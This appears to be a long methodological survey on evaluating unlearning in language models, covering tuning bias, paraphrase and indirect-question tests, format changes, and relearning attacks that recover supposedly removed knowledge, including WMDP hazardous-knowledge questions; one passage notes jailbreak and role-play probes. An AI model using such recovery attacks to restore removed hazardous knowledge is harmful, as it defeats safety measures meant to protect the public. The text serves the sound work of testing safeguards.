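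At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU won clearly and KL Min appeared to have no effect. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL Min won by a wide margin. Testing only one of these rates would have produced a clear ranking that the other rate would have reversed.

A single method can be just as sensitive to its settings. Chew and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer "I don't know" to questions about certain fruits. Three of the four learning rates they tried left its accuracy almost unchanged after eight passes over the data, and only the highest worked. A researcher who borrowed one of the lower rates would have concluded that the method doesn't work.

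Chew and colleagues reviewed eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks. Five used the same settings for every method, two tuned each method separately, and one didn't list its settings.

Their own search keeps the test out completely. For each configuration, they calculated

$$\text{selection score} = \text{mean retain score} - \text{mean forget score}$$

on the training examples only. Both means cover three question types, each with and without an image. They took the best stopping point in each of four subject areas (people, landmarks, car brands and fruits), averaged the four scores and kept the configuration with the highest average. Each area then used its own best stopping point.

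A proper tuning pool would have needed a third set of images. Each concept has only five training images, so Chew and colleagues decided not to divide them further, but they recommend a separate tuning set for benchmarks with more. The training and test examples use different images and wordings but cover the same facts, so the tuning excludes the test questions but still includes the facts needed to answer them.

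The search also has a fault unrelated to overlap, in that its range of learning rates may be too narrow. Eight of the methods have a learning rate, and on each of the two models, six of the eight ended up with the highest or lowest rate on their list. On LLaVA, RMU and KL Min both ended up with the highest. When the best value is at the edge of a grid, a better one may lie outside it, so a wider search could change the ranking again. Reviewers can check for this in any paper that prints its grid.

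### Choosing a rule

**A tuning pool**, a set of questions used only to choose settings, is the best default for a study that claims to remove a whole subject. At an accuracy of 30%, setting aside 273 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions raises the standard error of the final score only from 1.3 to 1.4 points. It also removes the bias from choosing the best run on the test questions, which is up to 2.4 points for 20 runs and more if the search was adaptive. Questions that test the same fact have to stay on the same side of the split, as in the previous section.

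With 273 tuning questions, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the researcher can treat every configuration within about three points of the lowest score as tied and choose the one that keeps the most general knowledge.

TOFU's 1% task has only 40 forget questions about two authors, which leaves fewer to set aside for choosing settings. A team could instead rehearse on two authors from the retain set, running the whole search as if they had asked for deletion and discarding the resulting models. It would then apply the chosen settings once to the real forget corpus, starting from a fresh copy of the original model. A study that reports forget quality also needs a retrained model for each rehearsal, which is feasible with a 1B model.

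**Scores on the training split** require no extra questions, but a setting can score well by suppressing the exact training examples even if the forgetting goes no further. This makes the chosen setting worse than it could be, but that is a safer error than inflating the test score, which doesn't happen here as long as the test examples are new.

Training loss is a much poorer guide for choosing settings than the accuracy of answers. In a TOFU experiment in *UnlearningSoup*, the training loss moved steadily in one direction while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. A researcher who watched only the loss would not have known when to stop. This is a problem for WMDP studies, because a forget corpus of scientific papers has no answers to score.

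A team can choose settings without using any forgetting questions by setting a limit on utility loss in advance. For example, it could increase the strength of unlearning until MMLU accuracy has fallen by two points, then stop and test forgetting. This works best when a method has one main setting for its strength. If it has several, many configurations will reach the limit, and the team will need a second rule to choose between them.

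The rule that Wang and colleagues used for NPO is an extreme version, because it selects whichever model has changed least. It would select a model that had unlearned nothing, so it works only if every setting in the grid causes some forgetting. It also guarantees very little about utility. Their NPO model scored 26.0% on WMDP, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 44.4%. If MMLU was the measure of closeness, a two-point limit would have rejected every NPO setting in the grid. Their RMU model scored 32.3% on WMDP and lost only about one point on MMLU, so NPO's lower WMDP score doesn't make it the better method.

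A rule that combines forgetting and utility in one number hides this kind of loss. The choice of formula also matters, as two invented models show. Chew and colleagues subtract the forget score from the retain score, while *UnlearningSoup* measures the distance from perfect forgetting and perfect retention:

$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{\text{forget}^2 + (1-\text{retain})^2}$$

| Invented model | Forget score | Retain score | Difference (higher is better) | DS (lower is better) |
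|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 36 |
| Harsh | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 44 |

The harsh model does slightly better by the difference, but the gentle one does clearly better by the distance. A team that tries both formulas after seeing its results is tuning another setting, so it should write down which formula it will use before the first run.

**Reporting the whole frontier** avoids choosing a single setting. *Forget What Comes Next* argues that the selection rule can change which method ranks first, so it plots the best utility each method reaches at every level of forgetting. The researchers widened each method's range of settings until the runs went from barely changing the model to reaching the target, which avoids the edge problem in GEMMU. This took about 2,400 settings and 2,000 hours on H100 processors.

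They summarise each curve by the area under it. An area of 1 means a method reached the target without losing any utility, and 0 means it forgot nothing. PINT, the method the paper introduces, averaged 0.95, and the best of the six others averaged 0.90.

A frontier shows readers far more than a single score, but it doesn't remove selection bias. Each point on the curve was chosen because it beat other settings on the benchmark's own questions, so the whole curve looks slightly better than it should. A method with more settings to tune also has more chances to benefit from this bias. Gradient ascent had only its learning rate to vary, while SimNPO had at least three further settings on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Much of the bias should cancel when methods are compared, because they share the same questions and most are treated similarly, but it remains in the curves themselves. It would be better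 to find the frontier with tuning questions, then score only the settings on it with the final test and plot those results.

Overlap between the retain set and the utility questions can also improve a method's frontier. On TOFU, models unlearned with NPO and another method, UNDIAL, appeared to have more utility after unlearning than before. Both methods had trained the models on retain answers that also count towards the utility score. The researchers therefore counted any utility above the original model's as 100% when they calculated the areas.

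**Hidden tests** prevent researchers from using the test questions to choose settings. In SemEval-2025 Task 4, a competition on removing sensitive content from language models, teams submitted code, and the organisers ran it on forget and retain data that the teams had not seen. Because the teams had to fix their settings in advance, the results also show whether those settings carry over to new data.

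Hidden tests fail if a team can submit many times and see its score after each attempt. A team can pick the best of twenty scored submissions just as it could pick the best of twenty runs on a public test. Organisers therefore need to limit the number of scored attempts and replace the questions from time to time. A research group can set up its own hidden test with little effort by asking a colleague to keep the test pool and score one final model per method.

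### Whether repeated tuning is needed

Researchers tune heavily because settings transfer poorly. In an example from *UnlearningSoup*, finding good settings took up to seven runs, and moving to another model or dataset took about six more. The paper proposes replacing most of these runs with averages of existing models.

Its main procedure, EfficientSoup, trains only two unlearned models. They use the default settings and differ only in their random seed. If $\theta_o$ stands for the weights of the original model and $\theta_1$ for those of the better unlearned model, the procedure tries mixtures

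$$\theta(a) = (1-a)\,\theta_o + a\,\theta_1$$

and searches for the best value of $a$ between 0 and 1, narrowing the range each time. It then mixes the result with the second unlearned model in the same way. Each mixture needs scoring but no training. For NPO on a 1B model, a training run takes about 20 minutes, while checking extraction strength alone takes about three seconds.

For gradient difference on Llama-3.1-8B, EfficientSoup took 1.5 GPU-hours, compared with 4.8 for seven tuning runs, and the paper's overall quality score rose from 6.2 to 7.2. On TOFU, EfficientSoup usually saved about 70% of the computing time. On WMDP, it saved about 63%, and accuracy on the hazardous questions was 0.7 to 1.4 points lower than with ordinary tuning for all seven methods.

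Gains in forgetting of that size are hard to distinguish from the effect of picking the best-scoring model. The WMDP score combines biology and cybersecurity and has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so picking the best of six equally good models with independent errors would lower it by about one point. But ordinary tuning also picked the best of six models on the same questions, so both scores should be too low by similar amounts. The MMLU gains are better evidence because they reached 4.9 points for gradient difference, which is far too much for chance on a test of about 14,000 questions.

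*UnlearningSoup* makes a good case that researchers can skip most of the training runs, but not that they can avoid repeated scoring, which introduces the overlap. On TOFU, extraction strength guides the search and also counts towards the final quality score. On WMDP, the full benchmark guided every step because there was no quick substitute. A finer search uses the same questions more often. In a TOFU test with a 3B model, going from two levels of search to four raised the quality score from 7.1 to 7.8. Some of that improvement is surely real, but we can't tell from this design how much.

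The procedure would work just as well with a tuning pool. Scoring six to eight mixtures on a few hundred tuning questions each would take very little compute compared with the two training runs, and the team could then score the chosen mixture once on the final test.

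## Testing forgetting with reworded questions and new formats

In a paraphrase test, researchers ask about the forgotten facts in wordings not used in unlearning, to detect a model that fails only on the original sentences. A language model can write the new questions in minutes, but careless rewording produces questions that even the model before unlearning can't answer, or that give the answer away.

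### Writing the new questions

A reworded question needs new wording and a new sentence structure but exactly the same correct answer. For *SAUL*, a GPT model rewrote each of 1,017 TOFU questions once. Its nine rules come down to these:

- Keep the meaning, the correct answer and the type of question (who, what, when).
- Change the wording and the structure substantially, share as few words as possible with the original, and copy no more than three words in a row.
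- Add no information and remove none.
- Output only the question.

A further instruction forbids replacing a concept such as a genre or profession with a related one.

Under these rules, "What does Ilse Varga's father do for a living?" could become "By what trade does the father of Ilse Varga earn his money?" The earlier question about whether she grew up around beehives or ovens would not qualify, because it offers two options and a model that knows nothing about her would be right half the time.

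The researchers then compared each pair of questions automatically. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two measures of shared wording on which identical texts score 1, averaged 0.21 and 0.50. The cosine similarity of the questions' embeddings averaged 0.93, which suggests that the questions mostly kept their meaning.

Such averages miss errors that matter, and two of the three examples printed in the paper seem to contain such errors. A question about an author's gender became "How does Hsiao Yun-Hwa classify herself regarding gender?", where "herself" gives away the answer. Another question had the birth date 05/11/1991 rewritten as May 11. For a different author, TOFU's own answer gives 08/09/1956 as 8 September, so 05/11 may well mean 5 November. Someone should read every reworded question in a test of 40, and a good sample of them in a larger test.

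### Checking that the original model can still answer

The original model has to be able to answer the reworded questions, as with any new test question. On TOFU, this check removes much of the test. The table shows the share of forget questions in the 1% task that a GPT-5.1 judge marked as correctly answered. PDU (primal-dual unlearning) limits how much retained knowledge the model may lose. The bi-level method is also called BLUR but is unrelated to the benchmark of that name.

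| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Share of the original model's score kept, original wording | Share kept, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 82.5% | 50.0% | – | – |
| Bi-level method | 36.0% | 49.0% | 44% | 98% |
| PDU | 8.3% | 36.7% | 10% | 73% |
| The paper's own method | about 1% | 1.5% | about 1% | 3% |

Rewording the questions, without any unlearning, lowered the score from 82.5% to 50%. The score on TOFU's retain questions fell from 90% to 57%. Poor paraphrases probably don't explain these drops, because the same procedure hardly affected questions about world facts (80.3% to 79.5%) or real authors (81.4% to 77.0%). The model had learned about the invented authors from a single wording of each fact, and much of what it learned was tied to that wording.

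About 20 of the 40 reworded questions can therefore show forgetting, so 50% is the right comparison for every score. By that standard, PDU kept nearly three quarters of the knowledge the test could measure, although it appeared to have kept only a tenth on the original questions. The bi-level method kept almost all of it. PDU's result depends on the task, since on the 10% task it scored about 1% on both the original and reworded questions.

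The paper's own method holds up much better, with reworded scores between 1.1% and 1.5% on all three tasks. (The paper prints its score on the original wording as 0.01. With 40 right-or-wrong judgements in each of five runs, no average between zero and 0.5% is possible, so this is probably a fraction and means 1%.)

*SAUL* also handles tuning correctly. The researchers chose all settings on the original wordings and reused them for the reworded test, so the new questions affected neither the training nor the choice of model. Its weakness is that it has only one new wording per question, and a model that fails on that wording may still answer another.

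### Many wordings for each fact

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, used three small language models to write up to 15 new wordings of each question. They put each wording to the model being tested, first on its own and then after three randomly chosen retain questions with their answers. These examples contain nothing about the forgotten fact, but they set a pattern of answering, which may bring out knowledge that the model doesn't show when given the question alone.

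A fact counts as forgotten only if the model gets every version wrong. Let $I_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers version $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, with $N$ questions and $m$ versions of each. The average and worst-case scores are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} I_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} I_{ij}$$

Suppose a test asks about ten facts, with ten wordings of each question. One model answers a single wording for every fact, and another answers all ten wordings for a single fact. Both have a mean of 10%, but the worst-case score, which counts a fact as recalled if any wording gets the answer, is 100% for the first model and 10% for the second. The worst case is the better measure for private data or hazardous knowledge, because a user who gets a refusal can reword the question and ask again.

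The table shows the effect on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people the model knows from pretraining. Singh and colleagues used nine wordings per question and removed ten people at once from Phi-3-Mini. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer.

| RWKU direct questions | One wording | Worst case | Share of the original model's score kept, one wording | Share kept, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
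| Before unlearning | 61.1% | 78.6% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 40.5% | 68.7% | 66% | 87% |
| NPO | 24.4% | 50.4% | 40% | 64% |
| DPO | 28.2% | 42.0% | 46% | 53% |
| Gradient difference | 0.0% | 22.1% | 0% | 28% |

Gradient difference appeared to have removed everything, but the model could still answer more than a fifth of the questions when they were asked in some form. The increases are also large on the researchers' own dataset, which has 100 forget questions about five lesser-known historical events. In the worst case, the original model's score on this dataset rose by 31 points, to 76%, and RMU's score rose by 43 points.

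Extra wordings also raise the original model's score, so the raw increase in an unlearned model's score overstates how much knowledge unlearning had hidden. On RWKU's fill-in-the-blank questions, DPO's score rose from 31.9% to 48.2%, while the original model's rose from 58.4% to 91.0%. DPO's score therefore went from 55% of the original's to 53%, which means the gain on those questions was not specific to DPO.

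*Learning What to Forget* builds this correction into its main score by dividing a model's worst-case score by the original model's. A final score of 0.2 is excellent if the model started at 0.9 but mediocre if it started at 0.4. The paper calls one minus this ratio "forget quality", a name TOFU uses for a different measure, a p-value.

The same paper shows how much a ranking of methods can depend on the wording. On TOFU's 10% task, three methods were almost tied on extraction strength, which uses the original questions and answers, but their scores differed clearly on the reworded versions.

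| Method | Extraction strength, original wording | Share of worst-case score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.706 | 100% |
| FUNDIAL | 0.047 | 59% |
| SatImp | 0.043 | 35% |
| ATWU, the paper's own method | 0.035 | 16% |

Part of this difference comes from the marking, because the worst-case score counts any answer with the right meaning as correct, not just the stored text.

Both papers use the mean for the retain set. A worst-case rule would count a fact as lost whenever the model failed on one awkward wording, which is too harsh for knowledge the model only has to keep in ordinary use.

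Readers should check how paraphrase scores are defined before comparing them. *Learning What to Forget* describes the paraphrase score of Singh and colleagues as a mean, but the current version of their paper defines it as a worst case.

### Guesses and marking errors

Worst-case scoring gives the model many chances to guess. If each attempt has an independent probability $g$ of being right by luck, the probability of at least one lucky answer in $m$ attempts is

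$$1-(1-g)^m$$

A model that knows nothing and guesses at random on a four-option question has a 98.7% chance of getting at least one of 15 wordings right, so under worst-case scoring it would seem to know nearly everything. Even on an open question with a 1% chance of a lucky guess, the chance of at least one correct answer in 30 attempts is 26%. Real models tend to repeat the same guess, so these figures are upper limits, but worst-case scoring is still unsuitable for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. TOFU contains many questions whose answer is just "yes". Singh and colleagues avoided this problem in their dataset by asking for specific names, dates and places.

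Their RWKU results show why a control is useful even for open questions. After gradient difference, the model answered 11.5% of the questions in at least one plain rewording and 12.4% in at least one version with retain questions in front. It answered 22.1% in at least one of these two ways, so it answered fewer than 2% in both. When the original model answered a question one way, it usually answered it the other way too. After gradient difference, the model may remember some facts so weakly that only certain prompts bring them out, or some of its answers may be lucky guesses. Giving the same test to a model that never learned the facts would help distinguish these explanations. TOFU's retrained model can serve as this control, but RWKU has no equivalent.

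The worst-case score can rise but not fall as a study adds wordings, so a score based on nine wordings isn't comparable with one based on 15. Papers should report the number of wordings next to the score.

The scoring method also has to give credit for a correct answer that is worded differently. Singh and colleagues give an example of how ROUGE-L fails at this. If the stored answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the correct answer "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17, while the wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash as a judge, giving it the question, the stored answer and the model's reply. Six people checked its verdicts on 360 answers and agreed unanimously on 96.7% of them. Changing the judge's instructions or replacing it with a newer model moved the scores by at most one point.

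### Whether the test wordings stayed out of training and tuning

Many studies now unlearn on several wordings of each fact so that forgetting doesn't depend on a single wording. This makes sense as a method, but the test then needs rewordings that are not in the forget corpus.

In their main experiments on historical events, Singh and colleagues trained on five rewordings per question. Phi-4-mini wrote these, while Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B wrote the test rewordings. Using different models is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee different questions. All four models received the same instruction, two belong to the same family, and there are only so many natural ways to ask who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials. A search for exact and near matches would show whether the two sets overlap.

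But leaked wordings can't explain their results, because the worst-case scores hardly changed when they trained without any rewordings, for 60 passes instead of 10. Their own method, JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea", scored 0% both ways. NPO scored 3% without rewordings and 6% with them, and SimNPO scored 29% and 32%. Only RMU did noticeably better with rewordings, scoring 12% with them and 19% without. The RWKU runs added no rewordings to the forget corpus, which consists of paragraphs about each person.

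The separation is weaker in tuning. The researchers compared learning rates and loss weights using the same worst-case scores they report in the main results, so the test wordings influenced the choice of settings. The effect on JensUn is probably small. On RWKU, they tried three learning rates for JensUn and did not choose the one with the lowest forgetting score, because that rate damaged retained knowledge more. A stricter study would use a separate set of rewordings for tuning and leave the test set unused until the end.

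### Reversed and indirect questions

A rewording still names the same subject and asks for the same answer. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, show how much this can leave undetected. They collected 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster and asked for each in three ways:

- A direct question names the disaster and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart.
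- A reverse question gives the fact and asks what it refers to, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.
- An indirect question leaves out the name and identifies the event by other clues, such as "the disaster of January 1986".

Each question had ten rewordings and five fill-in-the-blank versions. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to unlearn the facts using only direct questions, then tested it with new versions of all three kinds. The table gives the percentage of facts the model still revealed in at least one version.

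| Model | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 |

RMU would have ranked among the successes if it had been tested only with paraphrased direct questions, which recovered just one of 25 facts. Indirect questions recovered another 19. Peleg and colleagues found a likely reason in RMU's other mistakes. RMU disrupted the model's answers whenever the word "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, but not when it was in lower case. A faithful paraphrase of a direct question has to keep the name, so it triggers the disruption, while an indirect question avoids it by leaving the name out.

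The reverse results are harder to interpret. All the reverse questions about a topic have the same event as their answer, so a model that retains only a link between shuttle accidents and the name "Challenger" could answer most of them. A score of 100% may reflect one surviving association rather than 25 facts. Indirect questions are better evidence because each has its own answer.

The researchers also trained on a fuller dataset with reverse questions and a more varied retain set. NPO's score on reverse questions fell from 92% to 0%, and PDU's from 92% to 24%. But because reverse questions were now part of training, only the indirect questions still tested a new form. After RMU, the model still revealed 68% of the facts on direct and indirect questions together.

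**Look-alike questions** are a useful control for any of these tests. The suite includes questions that have the same form as the forget questions but are about something else, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run the 100 metres. After training on direct questions, gradient difference lowered accuracy on these look-alikes from 36% to 6%. Part of its apparent forgetting may therefore be a failure to answer any question of that form. A team can write these controls while writing the rewordings, by keeping the sentence and changing the subject.

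Some variations reveal too little to be worth the effort. When Singh and colleagues added fill-in-the-blank questions and hints to their rewordings, the worst-case score rose for only one method, by one point. Peleg and colleagues found that, after training on the fuller dataset, questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other jailbreak techniques revealed at most two percentage points more. Questions that ask about the fact indirectly seem to reveal more than further changes in style.

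### New formats

Forgetting may also depend on whether the model has to choose an option, complete a sentence or answer freely. Deeb and Roger tested this by running unlearning on plain-text facts and, separately, on multiple-choice questions, then testing both with multiple choice. The test format is new only after plain-text unlearning. After multiple-choice unlearning, a low score could mean that the model has learned to fail at lettered options. In their main experiments, which used plain text for unlearning, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions still fell, so the effect carried over to a new format, although retraining later recovered much of the knowledge.

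Models that also process images allow a wider change of format. The GEMMU benchmark covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Each concept in both the forget set and the retain set has five training examples and ten test examples. Chew and colleagues found that none of eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks had a full split. Five scored forgetting and retention on the training data. The other three had a partial split, and two of them divided the forget set but not the retain set.

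They used the new split to test nine methods. In a representative run, the model did worse on forget examples from training than on new ones, and better on retain examples from training than on new ones, so scoring on the training examples would have exaggerated both forgetting and retention. With the same data and settings, the gap between training and new examples was much larger for questions that showed the concept in a picture than for questions that named it. This makes sense because photographs of Tokyo Tower can differ in angle, light and background, while its name varies little.

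RMU on Qwen3-VL-8B gave the most striking result. On classification questions about concepts the model should have forgotten, its score fell from 88.8% to 2.48% when the question showed a picture, but only from 86.3% to 83.91% when the question named the concept. The model still scored 84.3% on pictures of retained concepts, so it hadn't simply lost the ability to process images. A benchmark with only picture questions would have shown almost complete forgetting, even though the model could still answer most questions that named the concepts.

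The type of answer also matters. The table shows the same model after it was trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten concepts.

| Qwen3-VL-8B, test questions on forgotten concepts | With picture, before → after | Concept named, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 88.8% → 65.2% | 86.3% → 86.4% |
| Fill in the blank | 82.6% → 7.8% | 78.4% → 38.9% |
| Free answer | 42.1% → 2.7% | 59.5% → 13.7% |

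This method would appear successful if researchers tested it only with free-answer questions, but classification questions that name the concept would show no forgetting. The model had learned to decline in some formats but could still use the knowledge in others. Researchers should therefore report results for each format separately, because an average would hide the format in which the model still uses the knowledge.

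### What new wordings cannot show

All the tests so far use facts or concepts that were in the forget corpus. Researchers can use new wordings, new pictures and indirect clues to check whether forgetting extends to other ways of asking about the same thing, but not whether it extends to other facts, however many versions they write. To claim that a model has forgotten a whole subject, they still need the separate pool of unseen facts described earlier.

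Retain scores show the difference clearly. Singh and colleagues measured retained knowledge on the 400 retain questions used in training, each in its original form and nine rewordings. They also tested 100 questions about related events that were not in the training data, again with rewordings. The table shows runs of 60 passes with no rewordings in training.

| Model | Training questions and their rewordings | Questions about other events |
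|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 52.6% | 60.1% |
| SimNPO | 70.2% | 45.4% |
| Gradient difference | 58.9% | 48.8% |
| JensUn | 49.2% | 50.4% |

SimNPO appears to have raised the model's knowledge by 18 points on one test and lowered it by 15 on the other. Rewording did not remove the overlap, because the model had learned the answers during training and could give them in other words. Forgetting can also be largely limited to the facts in the forget corpus. In the TOFU experiment by Kim and colleagues, the model's knowledge of facts that the researchers left out of that corpus declined little more than its knowledge of facts about unrelated authors.

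The table below shows how to interpret results on three sets of questions. "Seen" means the questions used in unlearning, "reworded" means new versions of them, and "unseen facts" means questions about other facts on the same subject. "High" means close to the original model's score on the same questions, and "low" means close to the score of a model that never had the knowledge.

| Seen | Reworded | Unseen facts | Likely meaning |
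|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The method has had little effect |
| Low | High | High | The model fails on the exact wording and still has the knowledge |
| Low | Low | High | Forgetting covers the listed facts but not the subject. This is the right result for a deletion request and a failure for removing a hazardous subject |
| Low | Low | Low | Forgetting extends to the subject, or the model fails at the format or in general. Look-alike and retain questions are needed to tell which |
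| Low | High | Low | The seen and unseen questions probably share a format that the model has learned to fail, and the rewordings avoid it |
| High | Low | Any | The model still recites the stored answer, or the rewordings are faulty |

Intermediate scores are common, and interpreting them requires the original model's score on each set. If a model drops from 80% to 40% on seen questions and from 50% to 40% on reworded ones, its final scores match, but it has lost half of its original score on the seen questions and a fifth on the reworded ones. The three sets should also use the same mix of formats. Otherwise, a difference in scores between reworded questions and unseen facts could come from the format.

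Low scores in all three columns, with good results on the controls, are the strongest evidence of forgetting that questions alone can provide. Checking whether the knowledge is still in the weights requires a relearning attack.

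## Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing on others

A relearning attack that trains on the test questions, as the hypothetical team's does in the first section, gives little evidence that the model retained the facts after unlearning, because the training may teach it the answers again.

Real studies still use this design. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, fine-tunes its unlearned models for one pass over the TOFU forget set and then tests them on TOFU again. Scores get worse for both BLADE and a rival method, PDU. But training on the forgotten question-answer pairs would worsen the scores of any model, including one that had never encountered TOFU's fictitious authors.

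Some researchers instead count the training steps a model needs to relearn the forgotten facts, since it should need fewer if it retains some of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. Methods designed to slow fine-tuning would also distort the count. On TOFU, the retrained model that Dorna and colleagues used for comparison provides a baseline, but researchers rarely have such a model for facts learned in pretraining.

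Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others, a procedure they call retraining on T (RTT).

### The steps of RTT

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that give no help in guessing one another. Divide them at random into an attack group, T, and a test group, V.
2. Make the model unlearn both groups, and score it on V.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, with the correct answers.
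4. Score it on V again.
5. Give the original model the same training on T and score it on V, for comparison.

Unlearning may have trained the model to fail on this kind of question in general, without removing the answers. If so, retraining on T can undo that effect, and the model will answer the questions in V correctly again too. If the answers to V have been removed, nothing in T can restore them. The unlearning has to cover V as well as T, because otherwise a high score on V would not show that the unlearning had failed.

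Deeb and Roger base the procedure on a strict definition of removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine a second world in which it is 1949 and the training data say so. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights from the two worlds differ only through the randomness of training, and someone who inspects them can't tell which world they came from. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method,

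$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from everything else the model knows.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so accuracy on V stands in for it. Deeb and Roger describe the developer's task as finding the method $U^*$ that does best against the strongest attack:

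$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

The expectation averages over different ways of splitting the facts. RTT is only one of the attacks in the maximum, so its result is a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. High accuracy on V means that the information is still in the weights, as long as the model could not have learned it from T. If accuracy is near chance, the information may still be there, and RTT failed to recover it.

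### What Deeb and Roger found

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on random incorrect answers, which presents each wrong option as a true statement. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain questions fell by at most 5% of its original value. They summarise the results with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

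On the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining (Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped), the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. RMU and gradient difference had clearly lowered accuracy before the attack, while random incorrect answers had lowered it less.

Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years questions until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing, but RTT still recovered most of the forgotten dates. The need to protect the model's other abilities therefore doesn't explain why RMU failed to remove the facts. RTT also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the unlearned Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues released with WMDP.

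The model learned the facts in the corrected birthday dataset by fine-tuning. On this dataset, recovery rates were below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers but remained high for RMU.

RTT might miss facts that are hidden one at a time, so Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained hidden facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays until it answered 98% correctly. They then ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the facts in the first half intact. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so unlearning had to suppress some people's dates while preserving others'. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and left it at 82% on the retained ones. RTT then raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. This is useful evidence that the attack works, although the researchers warn that facts may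 be hidden in other ways in models that weren't deliberately set up like this.

### How to read a recovery rate

Suppose that, after training on T, the original model scores 64% on V and the unlearned model scores 57%. The recovery rate is 57/64, or 89%. But a model that knows nothing still gets 25% on four-option questions, so complete removal would give 25/64, or 39%. Subtracting chance from both scores puts complete removal at zero:

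$$\frac{57-25}{64-25} = 82\%$$

The table applies both calculations to other invented scores, with the original model at 64% throughout.

| Unlearned model on V after RTT | Recovery rate | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 89% | 82% |
| 45% | 70% | 51% |
| 30% | 47% | 13% |
| 25% | 39% | 0% |

The correction makes little difference to Deeb and Roger's main conclusion, but it matters a lot for a method that partly works. Almost all of the knowledge may be gone even when the recovery rate is 47%, which a reader could take to mean that nearly half of it survived.

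Other papers use similar names for different calculations. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtracts accuracy before RTT from accuracy after it. If the invented model scored 28% before the attack, its recovery by that definition would be 29 points. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, divide one method's gain by another's, so a value above 1 means the new method recovers more than the method it was meant to improve.

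Ranking methods by their gain in accuracy can also put them in the wrong order. A model whose accuracy rises from 26% to 50% has gained more than one that goes from 40% to 55%, but the second model ends up with more of the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) handles this well by attacking checkpoints saved throughout unlearning and comparing two methods at points where their accuracy before the attack was almost equal.

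### The two controls

**The original model**, which has had nothing unlearned, is also trained on T and tested on V. Its score after this training is the right comparison, because training on hundreds of multiple-choice questions can make any model better at the format. Using its score before training would count that improvement as recovered knowledge.

An ignorant model is one that has never learned T or V. Training it on T and testing it on V shows how much a model can learn about V from T. Deeb and Roger ran this control on the birthdays, using a model that had not previously been trained on them, and its best score was 31.2%, about six points above chance.

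Those six points need not mean that the birthdays share information. The attack tries six learning rates, scores the model on V after each of six passes over the data, and keeps the best result. Each score is an average over two test pools of 157 questions, so a model that guesses has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{314}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

The highest of 36 such scores would average about 30% if their errors were independent, according to the best-of-many formula from the section on tuning. Picking the best pass separately for each test pool, before averaging the two, would raise this to about 31%. Scores from the same training run tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but 31.2% is still close to what guessing alone would produce.

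This control also helps interpret the two low recovery rates on birthdays. If the original model answers about 98% correctly, as in the hidden-facts experiment, the ignorant model's 31.2% accuracy corresponds to a recovery rate of 32%. A recovery rate below 35% is then almost indistinguishable from complete removal, at least by this attack.

Choosing the learning rate and stopping point on V is a form of tuning on the test questions, but here it makes unlearning look worse rather than better. This has little effect on a recovery rate near 90%, because the original model benefits from the same choice, but it could hide a case where unlearning worked. With five pools, a team could avoid this by training on three, choosing the settings on the fourth and testing on the fifth.

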